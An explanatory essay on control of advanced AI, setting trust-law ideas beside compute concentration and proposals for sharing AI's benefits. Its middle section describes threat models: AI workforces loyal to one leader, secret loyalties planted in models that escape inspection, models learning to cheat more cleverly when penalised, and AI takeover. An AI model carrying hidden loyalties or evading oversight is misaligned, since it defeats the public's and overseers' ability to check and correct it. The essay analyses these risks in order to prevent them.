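# Who should control advanced technology: trusteeship for everyone and the risk of control by a few

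## What it means to hold a technology in trust

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person or group holds property and has to manage it for the benefit of others. Families use trusts to look after money for children, and many charities and pension funds use the same idea. Some people now propose extending it to the most powerful technologies, above all advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A body of trustees would hold the technology, and the resources it makes available, for everyone. Others fear that a very small group will gain decisive control over AI and that the rest of humanity will have no way to take it back. Trusteeship does not by itself remove that danger, because a body of trustees is also a small group. Much of the argument depends on what "trust", "control" and "accountability" mean, and lawyers use these words more precisely than most people do.

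### A well and three trustees

Suppose a woman owns a well in a dry village. In her will, she leaves it to three neighbours to hold for everyone who lives in the village, now and in years to come. She is the founder of the trust, or "settlor" in legal terms. The neighbours are the trustees. They control the well but must use it for the benefit of the villagers, who are the beneficiaries.

The legal definition has the same parts. The trust developed in the common law, as the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) notes in its *Outline 1985 Trusts Convention*. The 1985 treaty lets countries recognise one another's trusts, and the United Kingdom took it into its own law through the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*. Under the treaty, the trustees can hold title to the well in their names, but the well is a separate fund and not part of their own estates. Where the law governing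 the trust provides for it, the baker's personal creditors have no claim on the well if he goes bankrupt. The founder may keep some powers. A trustee may also be a beneficiary, as the baker is, since he drinks the water too. A founder can also name a purpose, such as keeping the pump running, instead of people, though it is then less clear who may complain if the trustees fail in their duties.

The three neighbours' main duty is loyalty. *Duties and Power of Trustee* (2025), part of Utah's trust statute, requires a trustee to act solely in the interests of the beneficiaries. If the baker sells himself a corner of the well's land, an affected villager can ask a court to undo the sale without having to show that the price was unfair. The sale stands only in a few cases, such as when the founder's terms allowed it, a court approved it or the villager consented. A sale to the baker's wife or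 brother is also presumed to be a conflict of interest unless he shows otherwise.

Trustees also owe a duty of care, which means running the well with the reasonable skill and caution of a prudent person. A trustee who claimed to know more is held to a higher standard. If the founder chose the driller because he told her he understood wells, he has to use what he knows.

The duty of impartiality is harder to apply. The trustees must give due regard to each beneficiary's interest, but that need not mean equal shares, since a family with cattle needs more water than a man living alone. The worst conflicts are between present and future beneficiaries. Heavy pumping this summer helps the people who live in the village now but leaves less for those who come after them. The Hawaii House of Representatives' *Uniform Trust Code*, a 2021 bill based on model wording for American states, counts anyone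 with a "present or future" interest in the trust as a beneficiary. That would include the villagers' grandchildren if the founder meant to include them.

A trustee must also keep records, keep the well's money apart from their own, and send a yearly report that includes the trustee's pay to beneficiaries who ask for one. A founder can loosen much of this. In Utah, her terms can limit the general duty to keep beneficiaries informed. New Mexico law lets a founder's terms override most of the state's trust code, except for a few rules that include the trustee's duty to act in good faith. Utah law also requires even a trustee with "absolute" discretion to use it in good faith and in the beneficiaries' interests.

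### Trustees and delegates

A delegate carries out instructions, whereas a trustee uses their own judgment. In a dry year, the villagers vote by a wide margin to pump twice as much water, but the driller believes this will ruin the well. If the three neighbours were delegates, they would pump, and the villagers would be to blame for any damage. As trustees, they should take the vote seriously as evidence of what people need, but refuse if they still think the plan would ruin the well, not least because the children who will depend on it had no vote.

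People both like and dislike this about trusteeship. The driller may be wrong, and then the village goes thirsty needlessly, on the word of three people it never chose.

Trustees can use their own judgment, but a villager can still take them to court for acting carelessly or in bad faith. So trustees are accountable even though they don't take orders, and a delegate may not be accountable if the people who give him orders never check whether he obeyed. Many real offices mix the two roles. A member of parliament, for example, usually votes on their own judgment and then has to answer to voters at the next election.

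### Income, access and control

"Holding the well for the village" might mean three things. The first is sharing the income, where the trustees sell water to a bottling plant and pay each household a share. The second is access, where every household may draw water. The third is control, where the villagers have the power to set the price, deepen the shaft, sign the contract with the bottler or cap the well for good. A trust can give beneficiaries any one of these without the other two.

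Suppose a village receives only the income from water held in trust for it. Each household gets a cheque every January, while the water is piped to a bottling plant and the villagers buy some of it back in bottles. The trustees haven't broken the trust, since the accounts balance and the cheques arrive, and some villagers may well prefer the money. But the villagers have no say in the decisions, and one who thinks the contract with the plant is foolish can only write to the trustees.

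Trust law deliberately gives control of the property to the trustee rather than the beneficiaries. In Utah, a trustee has all the powers over the trust's property that a competent owner would have over their own. If the property consists of shares in a company, the trustee, not the beneficiaries, votes the shares, and must vote them in the beneficiaries' best interests. A Utah trustee with discretion over payouts may also rewrite the terms of the trust, within limits, unless the founder forbade it. The trustee must first give the beneficiaries twenty days' written notice but does not need their agreement.

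The same split applies to AI. A fund that owned an AI company could pay a dividend to every person on Earth and leave every vote with a handful of trustees. Most countries already have access to AI without control over it. Aditya Vashistha, a professor at Cornell University, made this point in a TIME essay summarised in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Schools, hospitals and government offices around the world use AI, he wrote, while people elsewhere decide which safety standards the systems meet, which languages they support and whose values they reflect. Anyone who promises to hold AI "for everyone" therefore needs to say which of the three they are offering.

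### The keys to an AI system

Control over a machine comes down to particular things that somebody has or lacks. Keys are whatever a person must control to run, copy, change or stop a technology. The well has a padlock on the pump house. An AI system has four main kinds of key:

- Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has them and enough chips can run it.
- Compute means the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models.
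- Credentials are the passwords and administrator accounts through which a person reaches the weights, alters the model or shuts it down.
- Legal authority is the right to give orders to the people who hold the other keys. A company's board has some of it, and courts and governments have more.

Running a large model takes several of these keys at once. If no copy is running elsewhere, a single key may be enough to stop the model, because the owner of the data centre can cut the power.

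Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their leading models to themselves. Other developers publish theirs, after which nobody can recall them. Outsiders cannot easily count who inside the companies has credentials. Governments hold legal authority and use it. For example, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 何 (2026) reported for the Taiwanese press that American limits on chip exports directly affect how much AI capacity other countries get.

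Compute is the source of control that outsiders can measure best, and it is concentrated in a few companies at every stage. One American company, Nvidia, took 83 per cent of the world's spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Its share of computing power is lower, at over 60 per cent by Emberson's estimate in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and chips from Google and Amazon make up much of the rest. Nvidia does not manufacture its chips. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs. Four or five customers brought in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking chips.

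Those customers now own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share alone at around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Stead and Hobbs say that just three companies hold over two-thirds of the world's compute. If so, Epoch AI's total would leave Meta and Oracle with about four per cent between them, which is hard to believe of two such large buyers, so the five-company figure is safer. Even so, Epoch AI does not track every chip, leaves out those smuggled into China, and compares chips by their top rated speed, not by the work they do in practice.

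OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the AI chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The ranges are wide (Google DeepMind's is 1 to 2.5 million), so it is unclear which developer used the most. A laboratory with a million H100s could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

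Still, Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute goes to users and work outside the leading developers, though it thinks these developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

AI compute is distributed even more unevenly by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. The estimate is based on customs records and, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, includes the chips that China makes for itself. The gap is also widening. 何 puts the American share for the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent.

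Compute also differs from a well in that its holder has to keep buying more to maintain their share, so anyone who proposes to hold it in trust for humanity needs a plan to pay for it. Emberson finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a company that bought nothing for a year would see its share fall to less than a third of what it had been. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

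### Power concentration and accountability

Power is concentrated when a very small group can decide matters for everyone else and the others cannot stop it. None of these market shares amounts to that. Each company controls something that others badly want, but none can yet do as it likes. Nvidia depends on TSMC's factories and is subject to U.S. export rules, and Anthropic trains its models on other companies' machines.

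Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case more narrowly. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they take power to be the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Extreme concentration then requires three things: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire such power, by routes ranging from a lead in software to a coup; they use it to disempower a majority of people; and the new order entrenches itself until nobody can contest or reverse it. On this account, a company that could disempower everyone but has not done so falls short of the extreme case. Someone deciding who should control a technology needs to worry earlier than that, so the broader definition is more useful.

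Suppose three trustees manage a village's well under the terms of a will. While a court in the next town can enforce the will, they are caretakers. If the court is gone and the well is the only water for fifty miles, the same three people rule the village, even with the same will and the same good intentions, because no one can stop them.

Accountability means being answerable to others who know the standard, can see what was done and can impose a penalty. The villagers know the standard if they have read the will. They can see what the trustees did if the yearly report is honest and reaches them. They can impose a penalty if a court will hear them. If any one of these is missing, the other two do little to hold the trustees to account. For example, a villager with a perfect set of accounts but no court could see that the trustees had misused the money but could not have them penalized for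 it.

People who worry about AI companies are often as concerned about unaccountable power as about market share. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), records a recurring concern that decisions in "a handful of boardrooms" could set the course of AI for the whole world. Most people affected by those decisions cannot see them or penalize those who make them.

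### Four answers

Opinion on who should control advanced technology divides roughly four ways. Some would give control to trustees, who would hold the technology and its proceeds for everyone, including people not yet born. Others would leave it with very few people, or with an AI system, because they believe a capable few can prevent disasters that a crowd cannot. A third camp wants many independent holders, so that none of them can act unchecked. The last would give control to elected governments, because voters can remove them.

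## How a small group could come to control advanced technology

Voters can remove a government only if other people act on the result. A defeated president leaves office because guards, judges, civil servants and army officers start taking orders from someone else.

### The people a ruler needs

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders, and a large workforce to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that this dependence spreads power through society. Anyone a ruler relies on can refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and several thousand soldiers seized Berlin and declared a new German government. Civil servants ignored its orders, workers across the country went on strike, and Kapp gave up within days.

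In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, a senior general needs some troops to act and the rest to stay in barracks. He sends battalions to occupy important buildings, threatens anyone likely to resist and announces over the radio that he has won. If enough people believe him, he does win, because each unit sees that nobody else is resisting and goes along. In an executive coup, a head of state uses his lawful position to remove the limits on it, which requires officials who will apply his decrees and police who will enforce them.

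Advanced AI could do this work instead. Davidson and his co-authors have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and breaking into computer networks. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that established democracies are at risk too.

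### AI workforces loyal to one leader

When a machine takes over a soldier's job, somebody has to decide whose orders it will follow. It could follow the law and the ordinary chain of command, or it could put one person above everyone else. Davidson and colleagues call the second kind of system "singularly loyal".

The main worry is about armies. A soldier ordered by the president to fire on parliament knows the order is illegal and may refuse, and so may his commanding officer. A robot would refuse only if someone had trained it to, and the president may have had a say in the training. Armed forces will probably be cautious about handing weapons over to fully autonomous systems, but a country afraid of falling behind a rival could rush such systems into service without proper safeguards. A powerful head of state could then push for systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal.

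A leader could also gain a lot of control without robot soldiers. AI systems in ministries and police forces could monitor opponents, censor the press and produce propaganda, work that used to require many willing officials. Replacing those officials with software would also leave fewer people who might resign in protest or leak documents. This would help a leader carry out an executive coup, which has no single day when people can see that it has begun.

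After a coup of either kind, the public would have little bargaining power left. Kapp lost because people across the country refused to work for him. If AI systems had been running the ministries and power stations, the strikers would have lost their wages and Kapp might still have kept Berlin. His own supporters would have been no safer. Dictators usually have to keep their generals and party bosses content because these people can turn on them, but a ruler with an obedient AI workforce could replace them too. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect that such a ruler would be unusually hard to remove. Because he would no longer depend on people who could refuse him, his rule would come close to what Stead and Hobbs call extreme concentration.

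### Hidden loyalties

A legislature that knows its army's robots answer only to the president can at least object, but it may not get the chance if their loyalty is secret. Davidson and colleagues describe AI systems that, like spies, appear to serve the law and the public while working for a small group. Unlike a human spy, an AI system can be copied as often as its developers like, so a few compromised systems could become an entire compromised workforce.

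Foreign governments or officials might plant a loyalty of this kind, but the authors think leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest danger. Today the head of an AI company would need engineers to do it, and they might tell others. If AI systems loyal to him had already taken over the engineers' work, he could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, and that generation could build it into the one after. No one else would have to know. A government might later buy the resulting systems, test them, find nothing wrong and put them in charge of weapons.

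This route works only if training methods are good enough to plant a lasting loyalty in a model and inspection methods are too poor to find it. The second condition is easy to believe. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. But if developers cannot reliably train a model out of cheating, a plotter cannot be confident of training it to serve him either. The danger is greatest if the ability to shape a model's goals improves faster than the ability to check them.

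### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves. Senior staff at an AI project, or senior officials, might use systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons to build up their power until they could stage a coup. They would not necessarily need their own army. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes the possibility that they could take over autonomous weapons that a state's military has already deployed. A fraction of those weapons might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

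The same systems would help with more familiar methods. They could advise on political strategy, write propaganda and look for legal weak points in a constitution. They would also make the other two dangers worse. A head of state could ask them how to bring loyal AI into the armed forces without causing alarm, and a company's leader could use superior AI researchers to hide an AI's loyalty from outside inspectors.

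Christiano sees a risk that a swarm of AI systems outside human control will try to overthrow a government, and perhaps succeed, as early as 2027. If AI systems could do that against their owner's wishes, obedient systems with the same ability could presumably do it on their owner's orders.

### Could a company overpower a state?

Exclusive access matters most if one developer pulls well ahead of the rest, and so far none has. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, because progress could then speed up enormously in an "intelligence explosion". If AI advanced as far in one month as it used to in a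 year, a company with a three-month lead would be ahead by three years of progress at the old pace.

At that point, Cotra says, only the leading company's AI might be able to defend anyone against the leading company's AI, so the police and the armed forces would have to rely on it. If the company had trained it to follow the chief executive's orders, the government would in effect be employing double agents throughout both. The company could also decline to sell its best systems and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of a vast lead opening up and calls the weapons scenario plausible, but she does not predict either outcome, and says a lot depends in both cases on how fast progress becomes.

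Nobody knows how fast that will be. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says a project's eventual lead depends on how quickly AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much of it the project can manage without outside help. It concludes only that the extreme case cannot be ruled out. The need for outside help is a real obstacle at present, since the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic could cut off most of the two developers' computing power. Even Google, which owns chips, relies on other firms to manufacture them.

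Companies have had the powers of a state before. In a Bloomberg opinion piece, Gautam Mukunda compares the AI developers with the British East India Company, which minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and kept an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. The company raised taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money.

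Britain nationalised the East India Company after the Indian rebellion of 1857. One reason for optimism is that the company never overpowered its own government, which won as soon as it chose to act. But Britain took most of a century to make that choice, and the Indians who lived under the company had no vote on the matter. A state that could stop a company may have little wish to while its legislators are profiting from it.

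Cotra considers trying to keep several AI companies level with one another, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and that a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep a private lead. However, buyers with bad intentions would then get the strongest systems as soon as everyone else did. The second would require companies to train models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify that companies followed both rules.

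One of Cotra's readers, commenting as Linch, thought it more likely that governments would take over AI companies, wholly or in part. The executive branch might then decide what goals the models have and when companies may release them. That would end the contest between company and state, but whoever ran the executive would control the technology. In a CBS interview quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly said he feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company, and suggested some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments. He has an obvious interest in keeping his company out of one government's hands, but he may still be right about the danger.

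### Elections that decide little

A small group might also gain control without a coup. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. She described one such scenario in a later interview with the charity. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections and grows rich on AI. The candidate who offers voters the nicest material benefits wins, and most people are content with that, while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy, choose what to invest in and shape what everybody else reads and believes.

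In this version, the owners of AI become very rich, politicians come to depend on them, and voters depend on payments they no longer have the power to demand. Nobody has to break the law or give an order that a soldier could refuse. Hadshar thinks gradual changes like these deserve attention alongside deliberate seizures of power. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of the interview, she also worries that existing checks and balances work at human speed. A court that takes two years to decide a case offers little protection if the situation changes every week.

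In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Firms needed workers and customers. States needed taxpayers and soldiers, so they had reason to keep the population healthy and educated and to avoid provoking it too far. If AI takes over most of this work, a state can raise its revenue from AI companies and has less reason to care how its citizens are doing. As people lose influence in one area, they lose it faster in the others, because wealth from AI buys political influence, which is then used to protect that wealth.

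The process Kulveit and colleagues describe might not leave a small group in charge. Each firm and ministry could hand decisions to AI because its competitors were doing so, until no human was directing the overall system. There would then be nobody in particular to remove, whereas Hadshar's oligarchs could in principle be voted out or taken to court.

A common reply is that people whose AI advisers really served them could ask where current policies were leading and learn of the danger in time. This is a good answer to the fear that humanity might lose control without noticing, but it is weaker against Hadshar's case, in which voters may well know who makes the decisions and be too comfortable to mind. By the time they do mind, strikes, tax boycotts and other ways of making a government listen may no longer work. The disagreement is about whether voters can still influence the government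 after most people's work has lost its value.

### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 26 November 2026 under the username nonplus, tries to estimate how likely the main routes are. The author puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent.

That figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, arrives this century. The second is that researchers solve the "alignment problem", so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is only an even chance that both assumptions hold, the same estimate gives a risk of about 12 per cent, plus any risk in the cases where one or both fail.

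Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already faces few checks at home, so victory abroad would leave very little that could stop him. The main obstacle at present is computing power. China, the autocracy best placed to try, has far less of it than the United States.
- The head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The company has the model weights and the politician has legal authority, so together they hold keys that neither has alone. They would still have to get past the courts, the legislature, rival companies and the next election, as well as any of their own staff who were willing to speak out.

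Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8 per cent. nonplus's main reason is that a government is well placed to notice when a company on its territory is growing too strong, and can step in. This also explains why the partnership between a politician and a company ranks so high, since the company's main obstacle becomes its ally.

All of these numbers rest heavily on judgment. nonplus gives wide ranges and says they mix gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are also gut estimates, only more detailed. Such a model can keep someone's guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence, and no one has ever seen a superintelligence, so there is no track record to draw on. If the 8 per cent for companies were really 16, company leaders would be about as dangerous as all the other routes together, and nothing published so far could rule out an error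 that large. The reasoning about obstacles is more useful than the percentages because readers can check whether governments watch AI companies and could act against them.

### Reasons to think the risk is smaller

Power is still spread quite widely. Hadshar points out in her profile that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1 per cent, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Anyone who wanted to rule everyone else would have to overcome all of these rivals, many of whom are armed and most of whom would have some warning. She also notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but rule by many separate autocrats is still far from rule by one.

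Cotra thinks this could change because, by many people's estimates, the leading AI projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. If progress is slower or more even, rivals will have time to catch up and governments will have time to pass laws. Much of the case for a sudden seizure of power depends on speed, and someone who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion can reasonably put the risk from a single company far lower than she does. This doubt applies less to the slower route, which doesn't require an explosion.

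A small group that tries to seize power with AI may also fail because the AI does not obey them. Christiano thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of the AI itself taking over would be something like 50%. He expects people to do better than that, but still regards the risk as exceptionally high. An AI takeover would leave no small group of humans in control, so this risk lowers the chance of a human seizure of power.

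A more hopeful argument is that AI could strengthen an old check on rulers, the refusal of soldiers to obey illegal orders. Human soldiers sometimes obey such orders out of fear or habit, or because they agree with them. A robot army trained to refuse every illegal order would not give in to threats, so a president who commanded one might find a coup harder to carry out than with human soldiers. Courts, legislatures and journalists could also use AI to watch those in power. Hadshar favors giving several branches of government access to the best systems, and Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier.

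This argument is right about what the technology could do, but it doesn't show that anyone will build it that way. A robot soldier that refuses illegal orders might look the same from the outside as one that obeys every order, and the person with the most influence over which kind gets built may be the one the first kind would restrain. So the hopeful outcome depends on somebody making rules, and outsiders checking them, before the armed forces come to rely on the machines.

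### What any arrangement for control must prevent

Whoever controls advanced AI, some people outside that group must be able to refuse to cooperate, and their refusal must have an effect. A law that lets a court overrule the group will do little if machines guard the group and obey only its members. The arrangement must therefore prevent the group from replacing everyone who could refuse its orders with systems that are unable to refuse them.

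Outsiders also need to be able to inspect how the holders train their AI, because a hidden loyalty would defeat any rule that assumes the systems are what they seem. Inspectors need access to systems strong enough for the job, so the holders must not keep a large lead to themselves for long. The same few people should not control both legal authority and the model weights, and a rule requiring several consents is one way to keep the two separate. Guarding against the slow route is harder, because it requires giving ordinary people a say in decisions that they keep after their work loses its value. Even those who believe that concentrated control might turn out well have to explain what happens if it doesn't.

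The same goes for trustees, since a board of twelve with sole control of a superintelligence would fall well within nonplus's limit of 25.

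## The case for holding shared resources in trust for everyone

People who favour trusteeship know that trustees are few. Their argument is about what any holder owes to everyone else, whether that holder is a board, a company or a government:

1. Some resources come from nature or from earlier generations, and so many people helped to make others that nobody can claim sole credit.
2. The way holders use these resources affects people who have not agreed to it and cannot, including people not yet born.
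3. Anyone who holds something that others have a claim to, and who could harm them by using it badly, should use it for their benefit.

So whoever holds such a resource should hold it for everyone.

Followers of the philosopher John Locke would dispute how the argument uses its first premise. They think a person can come to own an unowned thing by working on it, so long as enough is left for others. The second premise is true of many things that nobody wants to put in trust. A factory affects everyone downstream, and the usual remedy is to regulate it and make its owners pay for the damage. A trust makes more sense when the possible harm is too great to pay for afterwards.

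In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue that everyone exposed to the risks of superintelligence should also share in its benefits. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk if somebody built superintelligence. Since she couldn't collect compensation if the worst happened, they say, fairness requires that she receive a share of the benefits if things go well.

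Supporters of trusteeship also appeal to self-interest. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, and a second fortune is worth less to most people than a first, so nearly everyone would gain from agreeing in advance to share the winnings. The same applies to power, since most people would rather be sure of running their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of running ten people's lives. But this argument works only while the winner is uncertain. A country that already has most of the world's AI chips may feel it doesn't need such an agreement.

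### The seabed

In August 1967, Malta asked the United Nations (UN) General Assembly to take up the question of the deep seabed. Its memorandum, *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (UN, 1967), called for a treaty that would bar any country from claiming the ocean floor beyond national limits. Profits from the seabed would go mainly to poor countries. An international agency would take charge of it "as a trustee for all countries", with power to regulate and control everything done there.

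Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, made this case for the seabed in a November 1967 speech, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). Lumps of metal ore called manganese nodules cover parts of the ocean floor. Pardo cited an estimate that those in the Pacific held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. Existing law encouraged whoever had the technology to take the nodules. He expected a scramble like the colonial one for Africa, and feared that a few countries would seek "near-unbreakable world dominance" through control of the seabed. Countries that depended on mineral exports would also suffer, because large supplies of metal from the sea would hold down prices.

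An American congressman had asked why Malta was in such a rush. He thought new legal barriers would deter investors before anyone had learned to mine the deep sea. Pardo answered that countries should consider international control before events became irreversible. Both men had a point. Early rules may fit the technology badly, but waiting means negotiating with people who already hold what they want. Anyone drafting rules for AI faces the same choice, except that AI companies are already established.

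Supporters of the idea disagreed about what the trustee should do. Pardo quoted an expert named Christy, who wanted the UN to protect miners' exclusive rights, charge them rent or tax, and distribute the money. Two years later, according to United Nations records, Denmark took common heritage to mean that the UN alone should be responsible for overseeing exploration.

In 1970 the General Assembly adopted a declaration that spelled out and enlarged Pardo's proposals, according to Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to his book *The Common Heritage* (1975). The Law of the Sea Convention followed in 1982. Common heritage is now a legal principle under which a resource belongs to humanity as a whole and no state or person may appropriate it. The United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area* applies this principle to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area"). All rights in the Area's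 minerals belong to mankind, and an International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. The Authority must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard for developing countries, and make rules to protect marine life. Nobody may take minerals except under its rules, and the Area may be used only for peaceful purposes.

The minerals belong to mankind, but governments choose these trustees by vote. Under the Convention's text, published by the United Nations, the Authority's Assembly elects its Council, its Secretary-General and the board of the Enterprise, its own mining company. A U.S. Senate treaty document records that a 1994 agreement made binding changes to the mining rules. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Structure and Mandate of the Council*, four of the 36 Council seats are reserved for large consumers or importers of the minerals, which are among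 the countries with most at stake. One of the four is for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force, the United States.

The 1979 Moon Agreement applies the same principle to the Moon and other bodies in the solar system. It does not create a trustee, but its members promise to set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible. They also promise to share the benefits, with special regard for developing countries and countries that helped with exploration. Few countries have joined, and they do not include any of the three that have sent people into space on their own rockets.

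### Future generations, the sky and foreigners

Pardo was mainly concerned with a division between countries. Edith Brown Weiss, an American professor of international law, extended the argument across generations in *The Planetary Trust* (1984). She argued that each generation is both a beneficiary and a trustee, because it receives the planet from earlier generations and holds it for later ones. In later work she set out three duties: the living should leave their descendants a similar range of options, a planet in no worse condition, and fair access to what they inherited.

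Nobody appoints these trustees, since everyone alive is one. Unborn people also can't complain, so Brown Weiss suggested giving them a representative, such as an ombudsman. The representative would still have to guess what people in 2300 will want. The duty to preserve options handles this problem best because it requires the least guessing. This duty applies to AI because a generation that gave one group permanent control, however kind that group was, would take away an option that belonged to its descendants.

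In *Who Owns the Sky?* (2001) and *Capitalism 3.0* (2006), the American entrepreneur Peter Barnes proposed that actual trusts, run by trustees, should own parts of the commons, such as the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide. Companies would have to buy permits to pollute, and each citizen would receive an equal share of the proceeds. Barnes wanted the trustees to answer to future generations rather than to current politicians. Trustees who sold the permits would control the income, and if they also decided how many to sell, they could forbid pollution and therefore much of industry.

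In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argues that existing governments should hear foreigners affected by their decisions, take their interests into account and explain themselves. He compares countries to some two hundred families living in one crowded apartment block. Each family runs its own home, but its noise and leaks reach neighbours who had no say. He would still let governments put their own citizens first in many cases.

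This version needs no new world body, and each country's voters still choose its trustees. That also makes it weak, because the trustee is the same party that has to be restrained. The girl in Azerbaijan has no vote in the United States and probably no court to go to. Benvenisti's duties would require the US government to listen to her government about AI, but they would give her no power to forbid anything.

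### Putting the income from AI in trust

The mildest proposals for AI leave companies in charge and share the money. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an "American Equity Fund". Each year, large companies would be taxed 2.5 per cent of their market value, payable in shares, landowners would pay a similar tax, and the fund would pay every adult citizen. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a voluntary version in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached a noticeable fraction of the world's output, and the portion given away would rise with the profits. Such a promise is attractive because it costs a company almost nothing when it signs, but for the same reason it is doubtful that the company would keep it.

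Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the world economy would have to be to pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year out of 5 per cent of the world's income. For 7.6 billion people, the payments would total about $300 trillion a year, so the economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, which is about six doublings. At the pace of the past century, six doublings of income per person would take some two hundred years, but Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level AI. If that is right, generosity would become very cheap, and whether a rich country gave anything at all would matter more than whether it gave 1 per cent or 10.

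A national fund would presumably have trustees chosen under national law, while companies that signed a windfall clause would have to agree with one another, or with an outside body, on who should distribute the money. Neither group of trustees could forbid a dangerous training run.

Altman's fund would pay only Americans, though people everywhere would bear the risk. The argument from risk therefore supports a fund for the whole world, but no legislature has much reason to vote for one.

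Shares also carry votes. A fund that took 2.5 per cent of every large company each year would become an important shareholder within a decade, and its managers could gain some control over AI as well as the income from it. The law could give the fund non-voting shares instead. That would limit the managers' power, but the public would then depend on the companies' continued willingness to pay, or on a legal obligation that people may be unable to enforce once their work has lost its value.

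### Public ownership and collective knowledge

Some people make the bolder claim that AI already belongs to everyone. Developers train their models on books, scientific papers, computer code and conversations that people have produced over centuries, and the models would not exist without this material. On this view, the public should own the models because its knowledge made them possible.

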